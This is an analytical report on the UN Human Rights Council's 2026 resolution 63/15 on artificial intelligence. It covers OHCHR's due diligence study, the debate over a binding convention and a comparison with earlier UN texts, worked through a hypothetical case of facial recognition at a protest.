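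Within a year, the call to give up unlawful AI had become agreed language in Geneva, which made it easier to include in a resolution on AI alone. But the three versions also show the inconsistency that the core group of resolution 59/11 had wanted to reduce, as does the follow-up. The Council asked OHCHR for one study on AI and disinformation and another on emerging threats to free expression, including misuse of AI, although one study could probably have covered both subjects. OHCHR is to consult the special rapporteur on each, and both are due at the Council's sixty-seventh session.

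### OHCHR's report of June 2026

On 18 June 2026, OHCHR published the study that the Council had requested in resolution 59/11. The Council adopted resolution 63/15 less than four months later. The Council had asked about new technologies in general, but OHCHR concentrated on AI. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, OHCHR thought states' obligations had received too little attention compared with those of companies.

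Its central concept is due diligence. Most people in the field know the term from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, where it describes what a responsible company should do. OHCHR used an older meaning from general international law, under which a state has a legal duty to take reasonable steps against harm it can foresee.

García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* describes how OHCHR traced this duty to two disputes in which a state was held responsible for harm it should have prevented. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged land in the United States. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible when British warships hit mines in its waters. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines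 and had failed to give a warning, though it did not find that Albania had laid them.

These disputes were about harm to another country, but human rights courts have long applied the same idea to harm that people suffer within a state. In 1988, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state can be responsible for a disappearance, whoever carried it out, if the state lacked due diligence in preventing or investigating it. OHCHR relied especially on that court's 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency and applied its standard of "enhanced" due diligence to AI. This standard includes forward-looking risk assessment based on the best available science, independent monitoring, transparency and access to remedies.

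Under this argument, a state breaches its duty if it knew or ought to have known of a risk and did too little about it. Since researchers have documented algorithmic bias and automated errors for years, a government can no longer say these problems surprised it. A state can also be responsible for harm caused by a private company it failed to regulate. Because the duty is already part of international law, OHCHR did not need states to agree on anything new.

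States' duty to take reasonable care to protect people from private companies is well established. The enhanced standard is less so, because it comes from a regional court's advisory opinion about climate change rather than AI, and governments outside the Americas may well reject it. Climate policy can also draw on decades of independent science. The UN's Scientific Panel found that much of the evidence on AI comes from its developers, so a state that follows the best available science on AI may still know rather little.

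OHCHR responds to such uncertainty with the precautionary principle, which allows or requires action before harm is fully proven. If a government cannot adequately assess or reduce the risks of using AI in a sensitive area, it may have to do without the system. The government would have to show that deployment is safe, and the people affected would not have to prove harm. OHCHR identified law enforcement, border management, migration, welfare administration and military applications as areas where this may apply.

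#### Why AI needs more care than older technology

García Salamanca lists four features of AI that OHCHR thought make due diligence harder. AI systems are often opaque, and groups of AI agents that act on each other's outputs are even harder to follow. They operate on a large scale, so a small error rate can quickly affect a whole population. They depend on vast amounts of personal data and on correlations that may not be causal. A single product involves many companies in many countries, including chip makers, cloud providers, data brokers and firms whose workers label the training data. Exploitation of those workers can escape regulation because no single state oversees the whole chain.

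OHCHR did not accept these difficulties as an excuse. It held that they increase what a state must do.

It also recommended that states look for harm that affects groups or builds up over time. For example, a welfare office's software might ask applicants from one district for extra documents slightly more often than applicants from elsewhere. Hardly anyone would go to court over such a minor nuisance, but over several years thousands of families could lose money they are entitled to. An assessment that considers only individual complaints would miss this.

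#### What states should do at each stage

OHCHR's recommendations cover an AI system from its design to the remedies for harm. The table lists the main ones by stage, drawing on the University of Padova Human Rights Centre and CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

| Stage | What states should do |
| --- | --- |
| Design and development | Require human rights impact assessments that involve affected communities and technical experts; regulate developers, data brokers and infrastructure providers |
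| Purchase by a public body | Require an independent human rights impact assessment; put transparency, monitoring and accountability into the contract |
| Decision to deploy | Refrain from using the system, or prohibit that use, if they cannot effectively reduce the risks |
| Operation | Check for errors and discrimination in real use; require independent audits; keep a public register of government systems and publish the assessments |
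| After a harmful decision | Let people contest it, obtain human review and get an effective remedy; stop excessive claims of trade secrecy from blocking them |

OHCHR wanted states to repeat the impact assessments throughout a system's life and not only before launch.

OHCHR gave procurement particular attention, as the Working Group had a year earlier. Many countries have general requirements for public authorities to assess the effects of AI, but no binding standards for buying it from private companies. A government with good rules on paper can therefore still acquire an unexamined system through an ordinary purchase.

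For companies, OHCHR recommended what the Guiding Principles call a "smart mix" of voluntary and binding measures. It said that where risks are higher, regulators should be able to investigate, enforce the rules and demand independent audits. It cited the EU's AI Act, the EU's directive on corporate due diligence and South Korea's AI Basic Act as emerging models, though these differ a good deal. It also recommended more public participation and more cooperation between states, partly to keep companies from moving to countries with weak rules.

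Much of this resembles OHCHR's 2021 report on privacy, which already included impact assessments, public registers and bans on some uses. In 2021 OHCHR asked states to suspend high-risk AI until safeguards were in place. Five years later, it said that existing law may require restraint, which is harder for a government to dismiss than a policy suggestion. It also covered human rights in general, not only privacy.

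OHCHR included military AI, which most of the UN's work on AI in New York leaves out. The General Assembly limited the American and Chinese resolutions of 2024, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to civilian AI, and took up military AI in a separate resolution, 79/239, in December 2024. OHCHR could include the armed forces because human rights law continues to apply to them alongside the laws of war. Including them avoids having to decide whether software with both civilian and military uses falls within the subject, though it doesn't settle how a commander should assess a targeting system.

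The main weakness is enforcement. García Salamanca notes that OHCHR proposed no binding way to deal with governments that lack the will or the skills to assess their systems, and ended by recommending its own advisory services. Those services depend on voluntary funding. Due diligence also requires only a proper effort, so a government that has done many assessments can argue that it did enough even when people suffered harm. Independent assessors and oversight bodies, which OHCHR also recommended, would make that defence harder to abuse, but each government would have to create them itself.

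### The proposal for a convention

Some experts think only a treaty can solve this problem. In their February 2025 white paper, *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, Kriebitz and Corrigan asked the Council to promote a binding convention on AI, data and human rights. They already had a draft, the Munich Convention, which grew out of a meeting of experts in July 2024 and had more than 50 contributors. It would prohibit harmful uses of AI and set up means of enforcement. The white paper also argues for writing down people's rights to opt out of AI, have their data forgotten, receive an explanation and obtain a remedy.

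They first argue that existing rules are fragmented, mostly Western in origin and unevenly enforced. They also think the usual focus on one person and one AI system is too narrow. A convention could cover the entire supply chain and the collective rights of groups such as Indigenous Peoples. It would have good precedents, because states have often turned a general right into a detailed treaty. For example, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibits torture in a single sentence, and the later Convention against Torture sets out what states must do about it.

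This last argument is persuasive where the existing treaties are vague. Neither of the two main covenants contains a right to an explanation of an automated decision, and a convention could create one. Kriebitz and Corrigan are less convincing when they cite the Council's endorsement of the Guiding Principles and its recognition of the right to a healthy environment. Neither is a treaty, so both examples show that the Council can influence law and business without one.

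The first argument against a convention draws on OHCHR's mapping report. If the main problem is that states do not carry out their existing obligations, they may not carry out new ones either. A convention would also bind only the states that ratify it. The United States and China have each failed to ratify one of the two covenants, and the United States opposed even the appointment of the UN's scientific panel. A treaty without them would leave out the governments with the most influence over leading AI developers.

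Negotiation would also take years. The working group that the Council created in 2014 to negotiate a treaty on companies and human rights was still negotiating in 2025. AI would change a great deal in that time, though a treaty based on general duties would stay relevant longer than one that lists technologies.

One binding treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, and it shows what concessions governments may demand before they sign. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights pointed out that the convention has exemptions for national security and defence. The convention also lets each party decide how far its measures apply to private companies that are not acting for the state. A worldwide text would need agreement among governments that differ much more, and could easily end up weaker. Governments might then cite that text's exemptions against the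 broader duties that OHCHR derives from existing law.

For these reasons a convention was a poor first step for the Council in 2026, though it might eventually be the best way to create new rights and a body to monitor them. A resolution could be ready within months and needed no ratification. It could also let governments say whether they accepted OHCHR's account of what existing law required of them.

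## September and October 2026: how resolution 63/15 was adopted and what it says

On 24 August 2026, Bangladesh told the Human Rights Council that it and several other states would present a draft resolution on AI. The Council adopted the text six weeks later, on 6 October. The sponsors were probably able to move this fast because they relied mostly on principles and documents that governments had already accepted elsewhere.

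### Türk's call for red lines

The Council's sixty-third session opened on 7 September. That day Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for "red lines" on AI and for independent verification of its safety, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

A red line is a limit that no government or company may cross, whatever the benefits. Independent verification means that someone other than the developer checks whether a system stays within such limits. Each is of little use without the other. If states banned models that help people build biological weapons but outsiders could not test the models, states would have to rely on developers' assurances that they had complied. Without agreed limits, testers could measure a danger but would have no basis for saying that it is too great.

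In July, Türk had compared independent verification of AI to the trials and review that medicines undergo. But governments would decide how much of this to put before the Council.

### The other drafts

Governments had announced their plans at a meeting two weeks before the session. The United Nations' automatic transcript of that meeting, *Organizational meeting of the sixty-third session of the Human Rights Council*, shows how far digital technology had spread into the Council's other subjects.

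| Planned draft | Presented by | Connection with AI or digital technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Implications of AI for human rights | Bangladesh, Egypt, Nepal and others | The whole text |
| Accessibility for all | China and others | AI as a help or a barrier for people with disabilities and older people |
| Transitional justice | Switzerland, Morocco and others | Possible references to new technologies and documentation |
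| National human rights institutions | Australia and Timor-Leste | The institutions' role in monitoring digital technology, including AI |
| Women and girls and digital technologies | Armenia | Discrimination online, and women's part in designing and governing technology |
| Cyber harassment | Argentina and others | A technical update of a 2024 resolution |
| Human rights of migrants | Mexico | New wording on digital technology |

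The Council adopted China's text by consensus on 5 October. China presented it on behalf of 47 countries, up from 30 for the first version in 2024. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, said the text called on all countries to prioritize "innovation, inclusiveness, openness, fairness, safety and security" in new digital technologies, according to China Daily's *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026). AI can describe a photograph to a blind person or caption a conversation for a deaf person. It can also exclude people, for instance when an automated telephone service fails to recognize the words of a caller with a speech impairment. Jia's list does not include privacy, although such software may gather a good deal of information about a user's health.

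Switzerland led two resolutions on transitional justice, the way a society deals with past atrocities through trials, truth commissions, reparations and reforms. One renewed the special rapporteur's mandate. The other updated a 2022 resolution, and Switzerland had said in August that it might add references to new technologies. *The impact of AI on human rights* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swiss government release, according to which AI "has the potential to make a major difference" in transitional justice. That is plausible, because investigators often have far more documents, photographs and testimony than they can review. But AI also makes it easier to fabricate evidence and to dismiss real evidence as fake. Neither resolution seems to be mainly about AI, though the release may suggest a closer connection.

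Australia's draft could matter more in practice than its title suggests, because Australia wanted national human rights institutions to assess the effects of AI and advise on how to prevent harm. These are public bodies that monitor their own governments and are meant to be independent of them. About three quarters of the Council's members have one. An institution with staff in the country can follow up a complaint about a welfare algorithm much more easily than diplomats in Geneva can.

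Most of these drafts do not really compete, since each applies to a different group of people or institutions, although Arete News described the governments as vying to shape global rules. The rivalry was more likely over who would lead the Council's work on AI. South Korea and its five partners had led the resolutions on new technologies since 2019, and Bangladesh was now starting a separate text on AI, which had become the main subject of those resolutions.

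South Korea did not object publicly. It announced a joint statement that would stress "coherence across the Council's work" and the effective use of existing processes. This sounds like a polite reminder that the Council already had a process, but South Korea had also been calling for better coordination for years. Bangladesh had already said that its initiative was "not intended to duplicate existing processes or to create parallel mechanisms".

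The concern about duplication was reasonable. The UN Secretary-General had listed duplication, weak coordination and fragmentation among the problems in his 31 July review of the tasks that UN bodies assign. Several governments responded by asking for less. Indonesia promised that its new draft on child nutrition would not request any activity that needed extra money, and Australia moved its resolution to a three-year cycle. Bangladesh and Egypt made no such promise for the AI text, which gives the UN human rights office more work.

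### Who led the resolution

The core group consisted of Algeria, Austria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal, according to a press release from Bangladesh's mission in Geneva, which bdnews24.com (2026) summarized in a Bengali report on the adoption. In *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, written for the International Commission of Jurists, Velez (2026) correctly notes that Bangladesh and other states of the global South led the text, but the core group also included two European Union members, Austria and Greece.

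The eight countries brought a useful mix of experience. Austria was the only one that also belonged to the core group on new technologies, so it knew what governments had accepted and refused there. Algeria and Egypt had been among the first sponsors of China's 2024 General Assembly draft on AI, which initially had no Western sponsor. None of the eight is home to a leading AI developer, and their governments mostly buy or import AI systems. This helps explain why the resolution covers access, skills and having a say in how others regulate the technology.

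Yuval Shany, in his commentary for the Institute for Ethics in AI, counts 13 co-sponsors from four of the UN's five regional groups. The core group's eight states also come from four groups: Africa, Asia and the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe and its associated states. If all eight are among the 13, no Eastern European state was a co-sponsor.

The count of 13 co-sponsors may not be comparable with the more than 60 for the 2025 resolution on new technologies. Shany links to the draft, which lists only the states that had signed by the time the UN printed it, and more may have joined later.

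### From the announcement to the vote that nobody requested

In August, Bangladesh said that the core group approached AI "first and foremost" by recognizing its potential for information, education, health care, scientific research, public services and economic opportunities. It also raised the risks, particularly where AI systems "influence or support decisions affecting individuals". It said that international cooperation, capacity-building and meaningful participation had to be "an integral part" of the discussion. Egypt added that the development and use of AI should remain consistent with existing human rights law.

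All of this is recognizable in the adopted text. The list of benefits in Shany's summary is almost the same as Bangladesh's. The resolution also covers subjects that neither delegate raised in August, including the environment, working conditions, cultural diversity, open models and human rights due diligence. Some of these may be concessions to other governments or to civil society, but the first draft may already have included them, since a short announcement leaves out a great deal.

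Delegations had less than three weeks of the session to discuss the wording before the 24 September deadline for sponsors to submit their drafts. The Council had also shortened its public debates to save money. Speakers in general debates had 90 seconds each, and non-governmental organizations shared 15 minutes in each discussion with an independent expert or investigative body.

The Council adopted the AI resolution without a vote on 6 October, the day before the session ended. It was one of 37 resolutions the Council passed at the session, according to Velez. Bangladesh's mission, which was assessing its own work, called the adoption "an important milestone" and described the approach as balanced, forward-looking and centred on human rights. It had used some of the same adjectives in August.

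Agreement in the Council also has limited significance for the United States, the country with the most computing power. In February, it had urged the UN to focus on core missions such as human rights and leave AI governance alone. But ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a joint statement by civil society groups, lists the United States with Nicaragua as persistently failing to cooperate with the Universal Periodic Review of states' human rights records. A government that stays away from that review is unlikely to change its AI policy because of a non-binding text from the same body.

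### The sources in the preamble

The resolution has a long preamble and 23 operative paragraphs. Shany divides the preamble into three parts, which cover the sources of human rights standards for AI, the effects of AI on people, and the principles that should guide its use.

In the first part of the resolution, the Council mentioned the two main human rights covenants, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the Global Digital Compact and its own earlier resolutions. It also mentioned UNESCO's work, the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

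Of the documents listed, only the covenants are binding. But the list connects the Council's work with the bodies that the General Assembly created in 2025, whose founding resolution does not mention the Council. A delegate in Geneva can now cite the panel's findings as part of the background to an agreed human rights text.

The Council also recalled the work of OHCHR, the special procedures and its Advisory Committee. The committee had studied the effects of AI systems on good governance, and Poland and four partner countries planned an event on its conclusions for 23 September. The UN's money problems were affecting these experts. In August, OHCHR told the Council that it had been unable to organize the committee's session that month and that each special procedure could make only about one country visit a year.

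### Benefits and harms

The Council recognized that AI can help people enjoy their rights through better health care, education, research, access to information and development. In Shany's reading, it then mentioned, explicitly or by implication, a longer list of rights that AI could undermine. Most of these rights already have a basis in one of the covenants, as the table shows.

| Right or interest in the preamble | Main basis in the covenants | A possible case |
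| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-discrimination, including in profiling | Civil and political rights, Articles 2 and 26 | Border software selects travellers for searches by ethnic origin |
| Privacy | Civil and political rights, Article 17 | An insurer infers an illness from someone's purchases |
| Opinion, expression and access to information | Civil and political rights, Article 19 | A chatbot refuses to discuss a government's critics |
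| Participation in public affairs | Civil and political rights, Article 25 | A cloned voice tells voters that the election is on another day |
| Freedom from violence and harm | Civil and political rights, mainly Articles 6, 7 and 9 | A stalker uses AI to find where a woman lives |
| Decent labour standards | Economic, social and cultural rights, Article 7 | Warehouse software sets a pace that injures workers |

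China has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the basis for most of this list, and the United States has not ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which covers working conditions. Neither country is bound by the covenant it has not ratified, but both are bound by other treaties that protect some of the same rights, such as the convention against racial discrimination.

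The Council included the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment among the rights that AI may affect, although neither covenant contains it. Data centres use electricity and often water for cooling, and their chips require mining and manufacturing. People who live near a mine or power station may never use the AI system it supports, so a study of the system's users would miss harm to them.

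The Council treated inequality as a problem both between countries and within them. According to ISHR, it acknowledged that the adoption of AI has been uneven and that its development, and the wealth from it, is highly concentrated. Velez describes stronger wording, in which the Council insists that technical capacity must not be concentrated in the hands of a few. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the Council could have observed the concentration in one place and objected to it in another. The difference matters because a government can accept that a few companies dominate AI without agreeing to do anything about it.

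The preamble also refers to "low-resources languages", meaning those with little digital text or speech for a model to learn from. AI systems tend to make more mistakes in such languages. Researchers have often classed Bengali as low-resource even though more than 200 million people speak it, which may be one reason for Bangladesh's interest. If a health service replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot, people who speak a poorly supported language may get worse advice than everyone else, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Council also linked the subject to cultural diversity.

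It expressed particular concern for people in vulnerable or marginalized situations, especially children and victims of racism.

### People, machines and access to technology

In the last part of the preamble, the Council stated that "human dignity and human agency should remain central" to AI, from its design to its governance. Human agency is people's ability to make their own choices and act on them. It is a wider idea than human oversight. For example, if an official carefully supervises an AI system that recommends where children should go to school, the families still have little agency if they have no say in the decision.

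The Council also wanted transparency, explainability, accountability, accessibility and safeguards, together with "meaningful human oversight and access to effective remedies". Oversight is presumably not "meaningful" if an official approves whatever the computer suggests. The word does not specify how much time, training or authority the official needs, so it is less precise than Türk's description of oversight at the Global Dialogue in July.

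The preamble also covers human rights due diligence and impact assessments as ways for states and businesses to find and deal with harm from AI. It includes the participation of people outside government as well.

The Council called for skills, shared knowledge, technology transfer and access to open models for developing countries, so that these countries could have "full, equal and meaningful participation" in discussions on AI. An open model is one that people can download, run on their own computers and adapt. A health ministry, for example, could train one further in a local language and keep patients' records in the country, without depending on a foreign company's prices or permission.

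Open models are in tension with the Council's call for safeguards. A company that runs its model as an online service can block a user or correct a fault for everybody, but once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it or stop them from removing its safety features. A ministry that adapts an open model therefore takes over some of the developer's responsibility for testing it, and will need people who can do so. This is not a decisive argument against open models, because a country that depends entirely on a foreign supplier also has little control.

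### The law that applies

The Council began the operative part by reaffirming that AI can help and harm human rights, and that international law applies to AI's design, development, deployment, use and governance. Shany thinks the applicable law may include human rights law, the principles on business and human rights, international humanitarian law and the principles of the UN Charter.

Humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict. It requires soldiers, for example, to distinguish civilians from combatants. If the Council meant to include it, the resolution extends to military AI, but it creates no new rule because it only "reaffirms" existing law. Humanitarian law already bound states that use AI to choose targets, and the Council was confirming that new technology does not release them from it.

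On the day of the adoption, the Swiss broadcaster La Télé summarized the principle as requiring every stage of an AI system, from its making to its use, to comply with international law. It also reported that any application that does not respect human rights must be banned ("bannie" in the original French).

That may be the most important sentence in the report, but it is a journalist's paraphrase and may not match the resolution's wording. In 2025 the Council called on states to stop using AI that is impossible to operate lawfully, or that poses undue risks, until safeguards are in place. A reporter with little space could easily describe similar wording as a ban. But a ban would normally apply to making and selling a system as well as using it, and would not end when someone added safeguards.

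### What states should do

The Council called upon states to consider the effects of AI on human rights when they develop their own rules, and to take appropriate measures against the negative effects. A government can meet the first request by considering a danger and then deciding to accept it. To meet the second, it must act, though it still judges what is appropriate. La Télé specifically mentions measures against discrimination.

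States should take account of different national circumstances and capacities in these measures. A small country may not be able to afford a regulator with hundreds of engineers, but it could require suppliers to show the results of independent tests done elsewhere. However, a government that does not want safeguards can use the same wording as an excuse, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is unable or unwilling to act.

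Shany's summary also includes access to information about AI systems. Journalists and researchers need such information to find patterns that no individual could see from their own case. With loan figures for a whole city, for example, they can check whether a bank's software rejects applicants from one neighbourhood more often than those from others.

According to La Télé, the resolution says a human being must control any decision in which AI is involved. The Council probably meant decisions with serious consequences for people, since nobody could review every small decision made by email filters and search engines. That reading fits Bangladesh's concern in August about decisions that affect individuals. "Control" could also mean that people supervise a system as a whole and can intervene, without approving each result.

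It must also be clear who is responsible. This is harder with AI than with most products, since a hospital might use software from a local firm that adapted another company's model. If the software misses a tumour, the hospital and the two companies can blame one another. A government could act on this provision by requiring the contract to assign responsibility, though it should not let the parties sign away the patient's right to a remedy.

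### What the Council expects of companies

Judging by Shany's summary, the Council addressed companies mainly through the UN Guiding Principles. It mentioned the Principles in the preamble, along with due diligence and impact assessments for businesses, and its statement on applicable international law may also include the Principles.

Investors and campaigners can cite the mention of due diligence to a company even though it is in the preamble, because it shows that governments agreed on this way of finding harm from AI. Legal pressure on companies has to come from states. To take "appropriate measures" against the harm that AI does, a government will usually have to regulate the companies that build and sell the systems.

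### Cooperation between countries

All countries, including developing ones, should be able to take part in discussions on regulating AI. According to Shany's summary, states' own AI policies should also promote other states' participation in AI regulation. This is an unusual request because governments normally write their domestic laws without consulting foreigners, but the rules of a large market can determine which products are available everywhere else. La Télé expects regulation to come up at a world AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

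The Council also wanted stronger international cooperation and more coherence between AI initiatives. This was a reasonable request, although Council members had just added another initiative.

Finally, La Télé reports that under the resolution, states, the UN and others should support digital public goods, particularly to improve access to digital infrastructure. Digital public goods are resources such as open software, data and AI models that anyone may use and adapt. They can save a poor country licence fees, but they do not supply electricity, computers or a reliable connection, so free software helps least in places with the weakest infrastructure.

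### Follow-up by the Council and OHCHR

According to La Télé, the Council will hold a discussion on AI in June 2027, and OHCHR is to produce a report within about a year of the resolution. The report would be due around the Council's sixty-sixth session, in September 2027. Neither step creates a new body, in line with Bangladesh's promise not to set up parallel mechanisms.

Under the 2025 resolution on new technologies, OHCHR already had to bring governments, companies and others together before the Council's sixty-fourth session in early 2027. In its August speech asking for better use of existing processes, South Korea also encouraged states to attend that meeting. If OHCHR uses the meeting to gather evidence for its new report, the meeting could serve both resolutions at little extra cost.

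OHCHR's ability to do this work well depends partly on money. At the August meeting, Deputy High Commissioner Awa Dabo said that the office's regular budget for 2026 was $221.19 million, about 10% less than the year before. The office had received only around 80% of that, in instalments that made planning difficult, and it could not hire people for newly created posts.

Her account also gives some reason for optimism, because OHCHR expected to deliver all the thematic reports for the session that it had earlier considered at risk. It managed this for two of them by replacing larger consultations with smaller online ones, and it warned that several reports would arrive late and unedited. The AI report will probably appear too. But Dabo said that online meetings, often held in a single language, make it harder to include a wide range of people. Using them for the AI report could exclude many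 of the speakers of low-resource languages whom the Council had just mentioned.

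## What resolution 63/15 adds to the earlier texts, and what it leaves out

Governments had already agreed to much of resolution 63/15 before Bangladesh announced it. The Council's main additions concern the environment and the unequal spread of AI. It added very little on surveillance and protest, although facial recognition has worried UN human rights experts for years.

### The texts side by side

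The table compares resolution 63/15 with four earlier texts. Resolutions 53/29 (2023) and 59/11 (2025) come from the Council's series on new technologies. The General Assembly adopted the American-led resolution 78/265 in March 2024, and the Global Digital Compact followed that September. The wording in the third column comes mostly from the summary by Yuval Shany of the Institute for Ethics in AI.

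| Subject | Earlier texts | Resolution 63/15 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | 53/29 and 59/11: digital technology in general. 78/265 and the Compact: non-military only | AI alone; the law that applies may include the law of armed conflict | New as a Council text wholly on AI; probably wider than the New York texts |
| Life cycle | 53/29: "throughout the lifecycle". 78/265: eleven stages, including "sale" and "procurement" | "design, development, deployment, use and governance" | Repeats the idea with fewer stages, but adds governance |
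| Due diligence | 53/29: one of several safeguards, in an operative paragraph. 78/265: only "risk and impact assessments". Compact: companies should carry it out | Due diligence and impact assessments by states and businesses, in the preamble | Stronger than 78/265, less prominent than 53/29 |
| Human oversight | 53/29: "human oversight". 78/265: human review where appropriate. Compact: "robust human oversight" | "meaningful human oversight" | Slightly stronger |
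| Remedy | 53/29 and the Compact: effective remedies. 78/265: effective redress where appropriate | "access to effective remedies" | Repeats |
| Systems that cannot comply with human rights law | 53/29: "unacceptable risk", in the preamble. 59/11 and 78/265: states should stop using them. Compact: no such call | Appropriate measures against harm; the broadcaster La Télé reports a ban | Probably repeats 59/11; stronger if La Télé's wording is exact |
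| Surveillance | 53/29: facial recognition "can entail serious risks". Compact: surveillance laws should comply with international law | Privacy and profiling; too little on surveillance, according to ISHR | No clear advance |
| Freedom of assembly | No specific rule on AI at protests | Too little, according to ISHR | No clear advance |
| Environment | 78/265: part of sustainable development. Compact: sustainability "across the life cycle of digital technologies" | AI may harm the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment | Stronger, because it becomes a question of rights |
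| Concentration of AI capacity | Compact: "existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power" | Technical capacity should not be in the hands of a few, according to Velez | Repeats the Compact's concern and applies it to AI |
| Technology transfer and open models | 59/11: technology transfer on mutually agreed terms. Compact: access to open AI models, training data and computing | Technology transfer and access to open models | Mostly repeats |
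| Follow-up | 59/11: OHCHR study and meeting. Compact: scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Council discussion in June 2027; OHCHR report within about a year | New tasks of a familiar kind |

Resolution 63/15 differs in scope more from the New York texts than from the Council's own earlier texts. In 2022 the Council had already asked its Advisory Committee to study the human rights implications of new military technologies. Shany thinks the 2026 resolution may extend to the law of armed conflict. If it does, it can be applied without first separating civilian from military AI, a difficulty that civil society groups raised in 2024.

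The two texts also list different stages of the AI life cycle. The General Assembly listed "pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning". The Council's 2026 list has only five items and leaves out sale and procurement. A lawyer could fit most purchases under deployment, but the omission is unfortunate, since the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights had shown a year earlier how important a government's questions before a purchase are. The Council's list adds governance, which is useful because rules on AI can themselves violate rights, for example if a licensing authority refuses to approve chatbots that criticise the president.

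The record on due diligence is more mixed. The General Assembly's resolution 78/265 did not mention it by name, so its return in resolution 63/15 is a gain for anyone who wants companies to look continuously for harm. But the Human Rights Council had put it in an operative paragraph in 2023, whereas Shany describes it as part of the preamble in 2026. Campaigners can quote both passages, but governments under pressure will point out that only the 2023 passage is among the things the Council wanted done.

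The call to stop using unlawful AI matters most and is the hardest to compare. The Assembly "calls upon" states to give up such systems, but no state promised to do so, although Nover (2024) described the Assembly as "pledging" in GZERO Media. La Télé reported that the Council's 2026 resolution says governments must ban applications that do not respect human rights. If so, it went further than any of the four earlier texts, but more likely it repeated its 2025 call from resolution 59/11. Even if it did neither, the 2025 call still stands because the preamble mentions the Council's earlier resolutions.

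### Facial recognition at a protest

Suppose a government buys a facial recognition system from a foreign company. The police connect it to street cameras and the national database of identity card photographs, then use it during a peaceful march against the government. The system correctly identifies a nurse from a public hospital, and the hospital dismisses her the following week. It also mistakes a shopkeeper, who was at home that day, for one of the organisers, and he spends a night in a cell.

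More accurate software would have helped the shopkeeper but not the nurse, because it would identify more marchers like her. This is a problem for any text that relies on data quality. In resolution 53/29 the Council asked for accurate and representative training data and audits for bias, but a police force could fully meet both requirements and still frighten people away from the next march.

Under resolution 53/29, the government should pay attention to impact assessments, human oversight and explainability. The interior ministry could commission an assessment, have an officer confirm each match and go ahead with facial recognition. Under resolution 78/265, human rights apply from the moment the ministry starts to buy the system, because procurement is one of the listed stages. The Compact adds a commitment to keep surveillance laws in line with international law. Under resolution 63/15,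 the government should consider the effects on human rights when it writes its rules on facial recognition and take appropriate measures against harm. It should also provide "meaningful" oversight, which an officer with four seconds to approve each match would not provide.

None of this settles whether the police should use the system at a march at all. The government has to turn to resolutions 59/11 and 78/265, which call on states to stop using AI that is impossible to operate within human rights law or that poses undue risks to rights.

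The police can easily answer the first part by saying that the same system finds lost children and people who throw petrol bombs, so it can plainly be operated lawfully. The Assembly's wording allows this answer because it concerns AI "systems". The Council's 2025 wording concerns applications, which fits the case better. The application here is naming people at a peaceful march, and a government can stop doing that while still using the system to find lost children.

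The second part is harder to answer. Identifying everyone at a march creates a risk for them and for anyone thinking of joining the next one, and the benefit is small if hardly anyone has broken the law. A government that took resolution 59/11 seriously would switch the system off during demonstrations until it had safeguards, such as requiring a judge's permission to search for a particular suspect in a serious crime. But a government unwilling to do this could call the risk acceptable, because no UN text defines an undue risk.

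Resolution 63/15 would also make it harder for a government to argue that resolution 78/265 and the Compact do not cover the equipment of police forces with military status. In France and Italy, some of the officers who police demonstrations belong to such forces. The argument would be a bad one anyway, since crowd control is police work whoever does it.

The call to stop concerns the use of AI, and the company that sold the system does not use it. The company's responsibilities come from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which all four numbered resolutions and the Compact draw on in some way. If the company adjusted the software to recognise faces in the police's footage of crowds, it probably contributed to the harm and should help put it right. If it sold a standard product that the police later used at marches without telling it, the harm is still linked to its product,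 and the company should use whatever influence it has to stop the harm. It could ban use at demonstrations in the contract, enforce that ban by technical means, or end updates and support.

Resolution 63/15 adds nothing specific to this. The Council's July 2026 resolution on freedom of expression is more demanding because it covers developing unlawful AI as well as using it, so a vendor could not answer it by saying that the police, not the vendor, used the system.

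**What the nurse and the shopkeeper could expect.** The shopkeeper at least knows that something went wrong. Under resolution 78/265, he should be told that AI was used in the decision and should have an explanation, human review and effective redress, but only where appropriate. The police will probably say that telling him would reveal their methods. The nurse may never learn why she lost her job. Resolution 63/15 could help her indirectly, because it includes access to information about AI systems. A journalist who had the purchase contract and the dates on which the police used the system might find out that several people who lost public jobs that month had been at the same march.

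Every text in the comparison except resolution 59/11, whose main request on AI is the call to stop, mentions remedy or redress, but none specifies what a good remedy would be. The nurse would want her job back, compensation and her name deleted from the police file. She would also need a way to prove her case. The Working Group's suggestion of moving the burden of proof would probably help her more than the word "effective", because the hospital would then have to show that it did not act on the police's information.

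Older UN texts deal with the march more directly. In a June 2020 report on technology and assemblies, OHCHR advised governments not to use facial recognition to identify peaceful participants. In a resolution the following month, the Council expressed concern about facial recognition at protests. OHCHR asked states in 2021 to suspend remote biometric recognition in public spaces, and in resolution 54/21 the Council asked them to ensure that the technology does not enable unlawful surveillance. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has also written that using facial recognition to identify people in a crowd may infringe their privacy. A government that reads only the 2026 resolution on AI, as a ministry buying AI might well do, will find less guidance on facial recognition at protests than in texts three to six years older.

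### What the critics and supporters think

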